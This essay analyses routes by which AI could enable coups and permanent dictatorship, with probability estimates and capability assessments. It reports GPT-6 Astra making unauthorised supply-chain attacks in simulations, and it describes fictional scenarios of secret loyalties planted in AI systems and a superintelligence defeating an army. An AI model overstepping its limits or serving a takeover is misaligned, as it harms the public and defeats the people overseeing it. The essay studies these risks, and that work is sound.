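A government cannot be relied on to stop a company from taking power if the head of government is part of the plan. In nonplus's estimates, an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company is one of the two largest routes. The company supplies the AI and the engineers, while the head of government supplies legal authority, control of the armed forces and protection from regulators. The alliance also frees the company from fear of the state and the leader from fear that the company will refuse to serve him.

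Such a partnership could also grow stronger over time. Hadshar describes how seizing institutions, getting rich and interfering with what people know can each make the others easier. People who control a government or a leading company can enrich themselves and shape the news. They can then use their wealth to buy more political influence, and a confused public is less able to object. The experts she consulted disagreed about which of these matters most.

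In her fictional scenario, an AI company's executives join a government council. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give one firm 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on that company's technology, predict economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked. Members of the public ask their AI assistants, most of which come from the merging companies, and are told that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal is quietly dropped.

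In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a takeover in which elections continue. Voters elect whoever offers the nicest handouts and are content because they are getting richer, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment. Nobody stages a coup, so there is no single moment when soldiers could refuse to fire or judges could rule the takeover illegal.

The partners in such a scheme would have good reason to distrust each other. *AI-enabled coups* describes a fictional scientist, Nathan Reeves, whom the US government puts in charge of all frontier AI. He replaces his researchers with obedient AI and has it plant a secret loyalty to himself in every new system, including the ones the military buys. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

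A president who knew this was possible might hesitate to depend on software he could not check. The company's leader would have to worry that the president might nationalise his business or arrest him. A falling-out between them may be the most likely way for this route to fail.

The US government and AI companies have both cooperated closely and clashed openly in 2026. On 29 September, according to Görgen, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. It leaves audits to the companies' own boards and provides for no public authority that could receive reports or impose penalties. Two weeks earlier, Hashim and colleagues report, Trump had complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI after the leaders of all the major AI companies called for slower development and urgent federal legislation. Neither event is evidence of a plot. The agreement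 does suggest that a real alliance between the government and the companies might face little outside supervision, although the quarrel suggests it would be hard to hold together.

Voters are another obstacle. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Leading the Future, a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from technology investors and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. According to Hashim and Irwin, shortly before the midterm elections the fund reported no new donations for the previous quarter, while groups that favour AI safety had become major funders. Money from the AI industry does not automatically buy political support, at least while people can see who is spending it.

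### An autocracy that overtakes the democracies

The ruler of an autocracy already controls the army, the police and the courts, so he does not need to seize power at home. He endangers people elsewhere if his country takes the lead in AI and uses that lead to gain power over other states. nonplus ranks this as one of the two largest routes, along with a partnership between a democratic leader and a company.

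The country that leads in AI could gain faster research, better weapons and a rapidly growing economy. If progress was fast enough, it might come to dominate all the others. A summary of *AI-enabled coups* by its authors suggests that the best strategy for someone who wanted to rule the world might be to stage a coup in whichever country led in superhuman AI and go on from there. An autocrat who already ruled that country would not need the coup.

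The people at home who could stop a dictator are the generals, officials and engineers he still depends on. Other countries have more freedom to act, and for now American and Taiwanese companies dominate the supply of chips and computing power, according to figures from Stead and Hobbs. An autocracy would have to build its own supply or get much more out of fewer chips. The break-in at OpenAI suggests that such a state might be able to steal some of the research it needs.

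A lead in AI would not be enough by itself. Hadshar points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and that other states have armies and some have nuclear weapons. This route may be most likely to fail after the autocracy has taken the lead, when it tries to dictate to countries that can still resist.

Efforts to stop a foreign autocrat from taking power can make the other routes easier. In Hadshar's scenario, fear of China leads the US government to merge all American AI development into one secret project, which leaves a small council in charge of the best systems. Trump appealed to a similar fear in September when he answered the companies' call for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A leader may ask for many of the same emergency powers whether he wants to protect his country from a foreign autocrat or become an autocrat himself.

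### How likely the routes are

nonplus estimated the probability of each route in November 2026 for the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that also published *AI-enabled coups*. The total of about 23 percent for fewer than 25 people controlling humanity's future, including about 8 points for company leaders alone, assumes superintelligence this century and solved alignment.

Anyone who wants a figure without those assumptions has to multiply by the chance that both come true, then add whatever risk remains if they don't. For a person who thinks there is an even chance of both, the first part is:

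0.5 × 23 percent = 11.5 percent

The estimate also covers only outcomes in which a very small group controls humanity's future. A dictatorship that ruled the United States but not China would not count, but Hadshar's oligarchs would if there were fewer than 25 of them and they ruled the world, even though they never staged a coup. The probability of a successful AI-enabled coup could therefore be higher or lower than 23 percent.

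Breaking a question into parts, as nonplus's model does, can expose a bad assumption. But the model's inputs are gut estimates, so its result is still a judgement. That result can't be checked against past cases, because nobody has yet had a superintelligence.

A toy example, which is not nonplus's model, shows how sensitive such calculations are. Suppose there are five independent routes to power, and each succeeds only if five steps go right. If each step has probability p:

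chance that one route succeeds = p^5

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p^5)^5

| Chance of each step | One route succeeds | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% | 15% |
| 60% | 8% | 33% |

Few people could say with confidence whether a step such as "the courts give in" has a 40 or a 60 percent chance, yet the choice changes the answer more than sixfold. Steckler argues that the worst scenarios are improbable because a group would have to overcome every obstacle, even if no single one is insurmountable. The middle column supports this, but the last one shows that several improbable routes can still add up to a serious risk. The chance that at least one route succeeds is lower than the table suggests, however, because the routes share steps, such as one group gaining a long lead in AI, and so would tend to succeed or fail together.

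Other forecasts are much gloomier. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post on LessWrong, gives an over 50 percent probability that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default. It includes a simulation in which AI displaces workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond, and the chance to intervene ends around 2027. Its author expected to be wrong in specific ways and asked readers to challenge the model's assumptions. AI 2040's *Plan A* notes that *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same authors, predicted that the race to build smarter-than-human AI would end in either extinction or irreversible concentration of power. These forecasts concern different outcomes, so they contradict one another less sharply than they appear to from the numbers.

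The rarity of coups in mature democracies is more comforting, unless AI lets plotters act without other people's help or makes it easier to deceive those people into helping. Rivals, courts and governments will also react, and a forecast that ignored their reactions would be too high. The low figure nonplus gives for company leaders partly accounts for this.

The ranking of the routes seems more reliable than the numbers. A head of government starts with an army, legal authority and a plausible reason to demand the best AI. A company leader has to gain comparable power under the watch of a government that can shut down the company.

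## How capable the AI would have to be

The 23 percent estimate assumes superintelligence, but the argument's fifth premise is that AI short of AGI is enough. Some writers think that tools that only persuade and monitor people could do great political harm. *AI-enabled coups* focuses on systems that surpass top human experts, and others link the end of democracy to superintelligence. Much of the disagreement disappears once writers specify what the AI has to do, in what kind of country, and whether its owner's opponents have equally good AI.

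### Tools that only persuade and watch

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (2020) argues that weaker systems could be enough. His examples include software that tests which messages work, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and a "coach" that follows a conversation and tells a human persuader what to say next. None of them has to be good at anything except persuasion. A program can learn from millions of conversations, far more than a human propagandist can, and find the approach that works on one kind of person. But later experiments found that such tailoring added very little.

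Kokotajlo thought that even small improvements could matter, because ideas spread from one person to another. Suppose each new member of a movement recruits one more, so that recruitment stays level. If a tool raises that to 1.1, the movement gains almost seven times as many people per round after 20 rounds:

1.1^20 = 6.7

But if one new member in ten loses interest before recruiting anyone, each recruits only 0.99 others on average (1.1 × 0.9), and the movement slowly shrinks. Changes in opinion faded faster than that in the chatbot experiments, although people who join a movement with their friends probably stay longer than people who had a ten-minute chat.

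He also expected many people to use such tools on themselves, to become more faithful to what they already believed. This fits the petition experiments, where most new signatures came from people who already sympathised.

Kokotajlo himself did not think AI propaganda was likely to drive the world insane. He expected gradual progress, better defences and a modest decline in how well societies reason together, and he gave only a 5 percent chance that the problem was more important than alignment. The post's full title includes the phrase "AI takeover without AGI or agency", but when a reader objected that the post really described people concentrating power, he replied that this part of the title had been a mistake. The post therefore supports the claim that tools short of AGI can damage a country's politics and favour whoever owns the platforms, but it contains no argument that they could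 install a dictator.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) covers more than persuasion. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being a catastrophe itself. In one of the paper's examples, private companies build surveillance systems and sell them to the state faster than the law can adapt. Amazon's doorbell-camera business, Ring, had partnerships with more than 2,000 American police departments, and its staff advised police on how to persuade reluctant residents to share footage. In another example, social media feeds that reward anger polarise the public, and legislators become less willing to compromise.

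The paper uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential. By that definition, a stable repressive autocracy would count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The paper argues that AI surveillance makes such a regime more likely, but explicitly leaves aside how likely it is. Something that raised the chance from 1 percent to 1.1 percent would still be a risk factor, so the paper shows that weak AI can contribute to a lasting dictatorship, but not that weak AI is enough to produce one.

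Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, was more sceptical, even about much stronger AI. He rated as low the plausibility of a stable totalitarian regime imposing itself on the rest of the world, because totalitarian states are rare, and thought a small increase in authoritarianism more likely. He made an exception for persuasion tools, which he called a wild card and hard to analyse. He described his ratings as first impressions.

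### AI that beats the experts

*AI-enabled coups* sets a higher bar, and the best reason for it is that a plotter's opponents are capable too. A president who wants to stay in office illegally can already hire good lawyers, hackers and strategists, and so can the people who want to stop him. AI as good as those experts would save him money and might be less likely to leak, but it would rarely find a plan that his opponents could not foresee. AI better than all of them might find one. The AI would also have to be highly capable if he wanted to do without people altogether, since anyone whose job it cannot do can hold up the plan.

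This reasoning is strongest for a sudden seizure of power against alert opponents, and weaker where the quantity of work matters more than its quality. A tax office could harass the opposition's donors with a large number of AI auditors that are only adequate but follow orders. Inexpensive, competent AI also reduces the number of people a plot needs. If breaking into a company once took a team of specialists and now takes one person and a few hundred dollars, the plotter has fewer accomplices who might talk.

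### Superintelligence

The forum post *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* starts from the idea that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage. In its example, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), and the head of the project decides to seize power. If the president sends the army to capture the data centres, the superintelligence defeats the army. If Congress orders DARPA to hand the system over, the project's head can refuse, and Congress has even less force than the president to make him comply. Democracy then survives only as long as he allows it, no matter how democratic the country was when it built the system.

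The post describes two ways this might not happen. AI might progress slowly, with many people controlling it at every stage and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the superintelligence might refuse orders that violate people's liberties. To rely on that, its developers would have to make the refusal impossible to remove, and then they could not correct any mistakes in it.

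One reader thought the DARPA story unrealistic, arguing that the agency's staff would probably hand control to the government and that officials would see what was coming and intervene first. The reader also pointed out that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, did not take over the country, and that when Anthropic built a model that was very good at hacking, it started a project to fix security flaws. These examples are a fair reminder that most people who could abuse power don't. But Oppenheimer would have needed thousands of people to help him take over and govern, because an atomic bomb can't do their work.

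If the post is right, superintelligence would be enough to end democracy, but it may not be necessary. Another reader suspected that AI able to replace human labour might have the same effect. The post's argument is also consistent with near-AGI being enough in easier cases.

### What AI can do at the end of 2026

Hacking is the relevant skill in which AI has advanced most clearly. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a test on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Engineers spent five months building and securing the network and did not plant a way in for the AI to find. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a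 median of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best model AISI had tested completed a much easier network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main caveats: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The first caveat matters less for a coup than for ordinary crime, because the head of an AI company could switch off the safeguards too. The lack of a security team is a more important caveat. Real software and hardware can also be harder to break into. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither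 model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

A plotter would also need the model to stay within the limits he set. AISI found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it gets from a supplier. An agent that broke into a system its owner had never mentioned could expose a secret plan.

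Planning is harder to measure, because there are no trials of coups. Research is a rough substitute, since it also involves long projects with uncertain results. OpenAI published figures on its researchers' use of AI in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the share of tasks its agents completed without human intervention rose between March and October. It rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over that time, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

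A success rate of 46 percent is impressive for one task but very low for a plan with many parts. If a project needs ten such tasks to go right, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten do is:

0.46^10 = 0.0004, or about 1 in 2,400

If somebody can recognise a failure and let the agent try each task up to three times, the chance is:

(1 − 0.54^3)^10 = 0.18, or 18 percent

A plotter cannot keep trying to arrest the same general, the way a researcher can rerun a failed experiment or a hacker can rehearse on a copy of a network. The plotter therefore needs either much more reliable AI than they do or capable people to check the AI's work before acting on it.

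People also still do most of the high-level thinking. OpenAI wrote in September, in an earlier report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that high-level planning was a small part of what the agents did. Some of this is changing. OpenAI's researchers sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights, though they still complained about the agents' judgement.

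Military machines have advanced less. Martin put cyberattacks among the near-term dangers, because they depend mostly on software, and autonomous drones further off. So far he seems to have been right. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers, but people steered the machines from a distance. Some drones in that war can guide themselves over the last stretch to a target, so that jamming does not stop them, though a person has usually chosen the target. According to Steckler, people still launched and piloted most of the American army's drones in 2026. Remote control keeps soldiers out of danger, but they could still refuse an order.

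### The threshold for each task

The table divides taking and keeping power into eight tasks. The capability levels it lists are judgements, because nobody has measured the minimum an AI would need for any of the tasks.

| Task | Capability needed | What AI does in 2026 | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Argue as well as a good campaigner | Persuades better than champion debaters in text chats | Getting an audience and silencing rivals |
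| Censorship | Recognise forbidden subjects and calls to assemble | Chinese models refused 86% of requests for help with lawful political activity in China | Deciding what to ban and stopping what people do offline |
| Surveillance | Match faces and sort messages, with some errors | Facial recognition has reduced unrest in China, and chatbots can read messages in bulk | Acting on a match and guessing what silent people think |
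| Administration | Handle routine cases reliably for years | The US government lists thousands of active or planned uses, but no state has shown that AI can do half its officials' work | Unusual cases, repairs and contested decisions |
| Cyberattack | Break into well-defended networks unaided | GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run | Reaching equipment that is offline |
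| Policing | Find, arrest and hold people | Software picks out faces and licence plates for officers | Almost all the physical work |
| Combat | Fight and hold ground without crews | Drones and ground robots attack by remote control | Launching, steering, repair and occupation |
| Strategic planning | Outwit capable opponents for months | OpenAI's agents finish 35% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours | Setting goals, judging ideas and deciding when to act |

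Propaganda, censorship and surveillance need nothing close to AGI, partly because they can work despite mistakes. A chatbot that persuades only 4 people in 100 may still be worth running, and a censor that deletes some harmless posts still makes it harder to organise a march. As of this year, AI well short of AGI can probably also carry out cyberattacks, at least against companies. The difference between near-AGI and AGI matters most for administration and planning, which are harder because errors build up.

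Bengio's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so AGI is the wrong measure for policing and combat. The threshold for these depends on robots, batteries and factories, and AI would lower it mainly by designing and building them faster. Very capable AI could do this much sooner than people would, which is partly why robot armies worry writers who expect superintelligence but rarely those who study present-day AI.

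### Autocracies, weak democracies and strong ones

An autocrat already in power needs the least from AI, because he has police, courts that will convict and a television network to justify the convictions. The software's mistakes also usually harm citizens rather than him. China's facial recognition from the 2010s was enough to make some difference, so the threshold for this purpose is well below near-AGI. Better AI would let him monitor more people, for example by reading more private messages than human staff could, but he would not need it to plan anything.

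Plotters in a weak democracy may not need AI of any particular capability, since they have often succeeded without modern AI. AI matters to the extent that it improves their chances. Where the army is divided and few people trust the courts, a faction could use current AI systems to break into the electoral commission's network, flood phones with reports that the generals had changed sides, and keep ministries working with a small loyal staff. The faction would still need some soldiers. Near-AGI could well decide a close contest, but it might equally help the government discover the plot.

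Strong democracies are much harder to take over, because plotters would have to replace many loyal soldiers and officials or deceive them all at the same time. Replacing them would require machines that can police and fight on their own, which nobody has in 2026. Near-AGI might be enough to deceive them, but the deception would have to last until the plotters controlled the capital.

An elected leader who moves slowly needs a less capable AI. Tax audits, lawsuits, searches for legal loopholes and checks on disloyal officials are all desk work, and AI can already do part of each. He can keep a few trusted people to review the results, so a success rate of 35 or 46 percent is not a serious obstacle. But his opponents have several years and at least one election to stop him. The fifth premise is therefore fairly convincing for an established ruler and for democratic backsliding. It is weak for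 a sudden coup in a mature democracy, and weakest for a company leader who starts with no legal authority and no army, who may need the superintelligence in the DARPA story.

### Who else has the same AI

The same model can be decisive or nearly useless, depending on whether the other side has it. If the owners of a network can use GPT-6.2 Astra, they can attack their own system first and repair the weaknesses it finds, but if only the attacker has it, the owners may not know those weaknesses exist. Rival campaigns with equally good chatbots cancel out much of each other's effect. A modest system held by one side can therefore do more than a much stronger one that everybody has. Chinese police gained from fairly simple facial recognition partly because protesters had nothing comparable to use against them. Giving protesters the same software would not have made the two sides equal, because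 only the police had the cameras and the power to arrest.

The condition in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, that a new generation must not be able to overpower all the copies of the last, can be written as a rough formula. One group outmatches everyone else combined if:

its AI's advantage per unit of computing × its share of computing > everyone else's share

To outmatch all its rivals combined, a company with 20 percent of the world's computing would need AI more than four times as effective as theirs (4 × 20 = 80). With 40 percent, it would need AI more than 1.5 times as effective. This calculation simplifies effectiveness to a single number and assumes that the rivals all act together, which they might not. But it shows why the concentration of chips and data centres matters as well as the quality of the best model.

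Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a company can keep an ability to itself. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long these models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the American model Amazon Ergo was 177.

The gap in hacking may be longer. In mid-2026, AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability, and there has since been another jump with GPT-6 Astra.

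A few months can be worth a lot. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimate, from February 2026, that the length of hacking task AI could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the advantage of the closed models is:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag in months ÷ 4.7)

A lag of four months gives a ratio of 1.8, and seven months gives 2.8, so the best closed models could handle tasks about two to three times as long. The practical difference can be greater. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the Zero Energy network, while GPT-6 Astra, one generation later, broke in every time it finished.

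These comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model in October, so the company's leaders may be more than 93 days ahead of the public. That lead may also represent more progress than it once did. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. At that speed, models improve as much in three months as they previously did in nearly six. However, METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

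An established autocrat has little need for the newest model. One that is three months old can read his citizens' messages almost as well, and if it is open-weight, he can download it and no foreign supplier can switch it off. He still needs enough chips to run it on a whole population's messages. Someone planning to overthrow a strong democracy would need abilities that its government did not have, and open-weight models cannot provide those, because the government can download them too.

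## Why such a regime might last

The argument's fourth premise is that a dictatorship with an AI police state would be very hard to reverse, even though the dictator could still die, lose a war or fall out with his generals. Whether that is right depends on what has ended dictatorships and how much of it AI could prevent.

### How dictatorships have ended

Dictators most often lose power to people who work for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. The other 50 were assassinated or gave way to public pressure for democracy.

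Removing a dictator often leaves the dictatorship in place. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, studied 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as continuous as long as its leaders come from the same group under the same basic rules, so Egypt's regime survived the assassination of Anwar Sadat because Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over. Dictators lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another dictatorship, as when Muslim clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979.

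Some kinds of dictatorship last much longer than others. About 13 percent of military regimes collapsed each year, compared with about 2 percent of monarchies.

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes from 1789 onward, including democracies. Coups were again the most common ending, and a leader's natural death was among the rarest. Regimes were more likely to break down in poor countries and when the economy was growing slowly or shrinking. A slump lowers people's incomes and leaves the government less money to pay its supporters. It also affects everyone at once, so angry people have reason to think that others are angry too.

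### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same chance h of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving for T years is:

(1 − h)^T

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 50 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes, 1946–2010) | 0.1% | practically zero |
| 5% | 8% | practically zero |
| 2% (monarchies, 1946–2010) | 36% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.1% | 95% | 37% |
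| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% |

A regime would have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years if its risk of falling were about 0.07 percent a year, roughly a thirtieth of the rate for monarchies. The premise therefore depends on whether AI can push that risk close to zero and keep it there.

Removing only the most common causes of collapse would not be enough for a regime to last many centuries. Suppose AI eliminated every internal danger, including coups and revolts, but left a 0.5 percent annual chance of defeat by a foreign power. The regime would have a 78 percent chance of lasting 50 years, a lifetime for most of its subjects, but only a 0.7 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

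Even if AI-backed dictatorships had a poor average record, a few could be very durable. If nine in ten had a 5 percent yearly risk of collapse and the tenth had a 0.1 percent risk, almost 4 percent of all of them would still last 1,000 years, nearly all from the lower-risk group. Somebody can therefore worry about permanent dictatorship while accepting that most attempts would fail.

### Caplan on succession and world government

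In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked what would let a totalitarian regime, one that tries to control nearly every part of life, last indefinitely. According to the summary of his history in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, such regimes have ended in one of two ways. Foreign armies defeated some, as in the Second World War, and new leaders relaxed others, as Nikita Khrushchev did after Stalin and Deng Xiaoping did after Mao.

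Caplan's argument is consistent with the finding that regimes rarely end when a leader dies, because he was interested in how long the terror lasts rather than how long the regime does. The Soviet Communist Party ruled for another 38 years after Stalin's death, but it became far less murderous. By Caplan's measure, the deaths of Stalin and Mao mattered a great deal.

A totalitarian party could avoid this by choosing successors as committed as its founders. But people fit to run a modern state have to know something about the rest of the world, and what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. If the party shuts them off from the outside, the country risks falling dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) concluded from this dilemma that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and that the great political danger is movement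 towards world government. A world government would have no rivals to fall behind, and its future leaders would have no freer country to compare it with.

In a passage he quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork. His chapter also puts the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall and 25 percent if it falls to one, which shows how much he thought rivals mattered. He therefore warned that people who want a world government to deal with global catastrophes might be preparing the way for something worse.

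### How AI could weaken each cause

AI could remove the need for succession by keeping a dictator, or copies of him, in power indefinitely. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, considers a scenario in which Stalin could upload his mind to a computer or train an AGI to closely imitate his personality. He could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. AI medical research might also slow or stop ageing. A ruler who expected to live for centuries would have a selfish reason to make his regime last that long, even if he cared nothing for his ideology.

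Coups would become less likely if AI replaced the officials and soldiers who carry them out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Because the saved model does not change, its loyalty would not fade over time as a human guard's may.

They expect AI to help prevent revolt by improving both surveillance and lie detection. Accurate lie detectors would remove much of the protection that people now get from keeping their opinions to themselves. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems with preferences chosen by their makers, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule a population designed to support him. He would not need to spy on it,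 so a permanent dictatorship might not be totalitarian.

Economic failure is the only cause that AI could reduce without repression. Djuve and colleagues found that high incomes and fast growth help protect regimes, and a government enriched by AI could afford more police and more generous benefits. In the early years, though, mass unemployment could create the kind of shared grievance that leads people to protest.

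That leaves foreign defeat, which AI could make less likely if one country pulls far enough ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example of how a small lead could grow. In ordinary exponential growth, a country that is always one year ahead of another on the same path stays ahead by the same ratio. But if growth itself keeps accelerating, so that the size of an economy after time t is e^(t²), the ratio between a leader and a follower one step behind is:

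e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's when t is 1 and about 150 times as large when t is 2, although the follower is no further behind in time. Nobody knows whether an AI economy would grow like this. If it did, anyone else's army might soon be no threat to the leader.

A regime could also be safe without conquering its rivals. MacAskill describes a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that every state can hold its territory. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until people invented ways to overcome them. He thinks such an advantage could become permanent once no important technologies are left to discover, and that the distances between stars might have a similar effect if people settle space. Each dictatorship would then be secure within its own borders, however many democracies survived elsewhere.

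### How an AGI could preserve a regime's goals

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that a regime could become permanent. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define a feature of the world as locked in when its long-run outcome goes from very uncertain to much less uncertain. MacAskill recaps the argument in his Forethought essay, starting with a country, company or alliance that already dominates the world and wants to make its constitution permanent.

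The regime first has to preserve the meaning of its constitution. Written constitutions survive for centuries, but each generation of judges reads the words differently. The dominant power would instead train an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. The AGI could then apply the rules as the founders intended, even in cases nobody had foreseen.

The second step is to protect that AGI from damage. Its goals are contained in its weights, the long list of numbers that determines how it behaves, and a computer can copy numbers exactly. The regime would store copies in several places and compare them regularly. If one copy differed from the rest, the majority version would replace it. With three copies, each with a chance p of developing an error in the same place between checks, the chance that the majority is wrong is:

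3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 3 in a million, and each additional pair of copies reduces it much further. Human institutions have nothing comparable, since even a church that preserves its scripture word for word cannot preserve its bishops.

An AGI that runs a country also has to keep learning, and learning changes its weights. So the regime would periodically reload the original version and have it check that the newer systems still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American Constitution means, rather than relying on the Supreme Court.

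The regime would enforce the constitution through military and police systems that would all obey it and refer disputes to the AGI. These systems would also watch for anyone trying to build armed machines that did not obey the constitution, because such machines would be the most obvious way to overthrow the regime.

The last requirement is that no outsider can destroy the arrangement. A power that dominates the world already meets it. Two or more powers might also meet it by signing a treaty and building it into all their armed AI systems, provided each could inspect the others' systems well enough to trust them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that such a treaty might continue to bind its signatories even if they all came to regret it.

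These steps would secure a good constitution just as they would a tyrant's. MacAskill thinks the American founders might turn out to have locked in some of their liberal values, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into its institutions.

### Buying time

A new dictatorship would not need all of this on its first day. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is very likely to survive for 10 years uses them to make itself secure for another 20, and uses those to secure the next 40. Whether this leads to permanence depends on whether each period is safer than the last. Suppose the first period carries a 10 percent risk of collapse and every later one carries half the risk of the one before:

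0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … = 0.81

The regime has an 81 percent chance of lasting forever. But if the risk remains at 10 percent for every period, its chance of surviving ten periods is only 35 percent, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. Ten doubling periods would last more than 10,000 years, however, so people living under the regime would notice little difference.

Near-AGI matters to the permanence argument mainly because it could help a dictator stay in power until better AI arrives, even if it cannot run an eternal constitution. A regime with a 5 percent risk of collapse each year has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. If near-AGI surveillance reduced the yearly risk to 2 percent, that chance would be 82 percent. MacAskill therefore thinks the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent rule exists.

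He does not think permanence is inevitable. He estimates that events this century will remove only about a third of the variance (a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ) in how valuable the future turns out to be.

### What could still bring it down

The survival formula assumes a constant risk, but regimes tend to fall in waves. Between 1880 and the First World War, 1 to 5 percent of them broke down in a typical year, according to Djuve and colleagues. In 1848, when revolution spread across Europe, about 20 percent did. Suppose an AI-backed regime has a yearly risk of only 0.1 percent in normal times, but once a century faces a crisis with a 20 percent chance of destroying it. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is:

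0.999^990 × 0.8^10 = 0.04, or 4 percent

Without the ten crises it would have been 37 percent. MacAskill responds that advanced AI would foresee most disasters, and that technological upheavals would stop once nothing major was left to invent. That may be true in the long run, but he and Moorhouse also expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into about a decade. That would make the regime's early years the most turbulent in history, and it would have to survive them before the upheavals stopped.

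Copying protects an AI's goals from damage, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the original. If the original model has misunderstood the constitution, or only pretends to support it, every copy will do the same. Checking new systems against the original also has limits, because the original was trained only on the world of its makers' time. After a few centuries, it might have to judge far more capable systems on questions that did not exist when it was made. A regime could forbid its AI to learn, but that would make surprises harder to handle. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain convincingly how to keep an AI's goals from decaying, but their answer to misjudgement depends on solving alignment thoroughly, which nobody has done.

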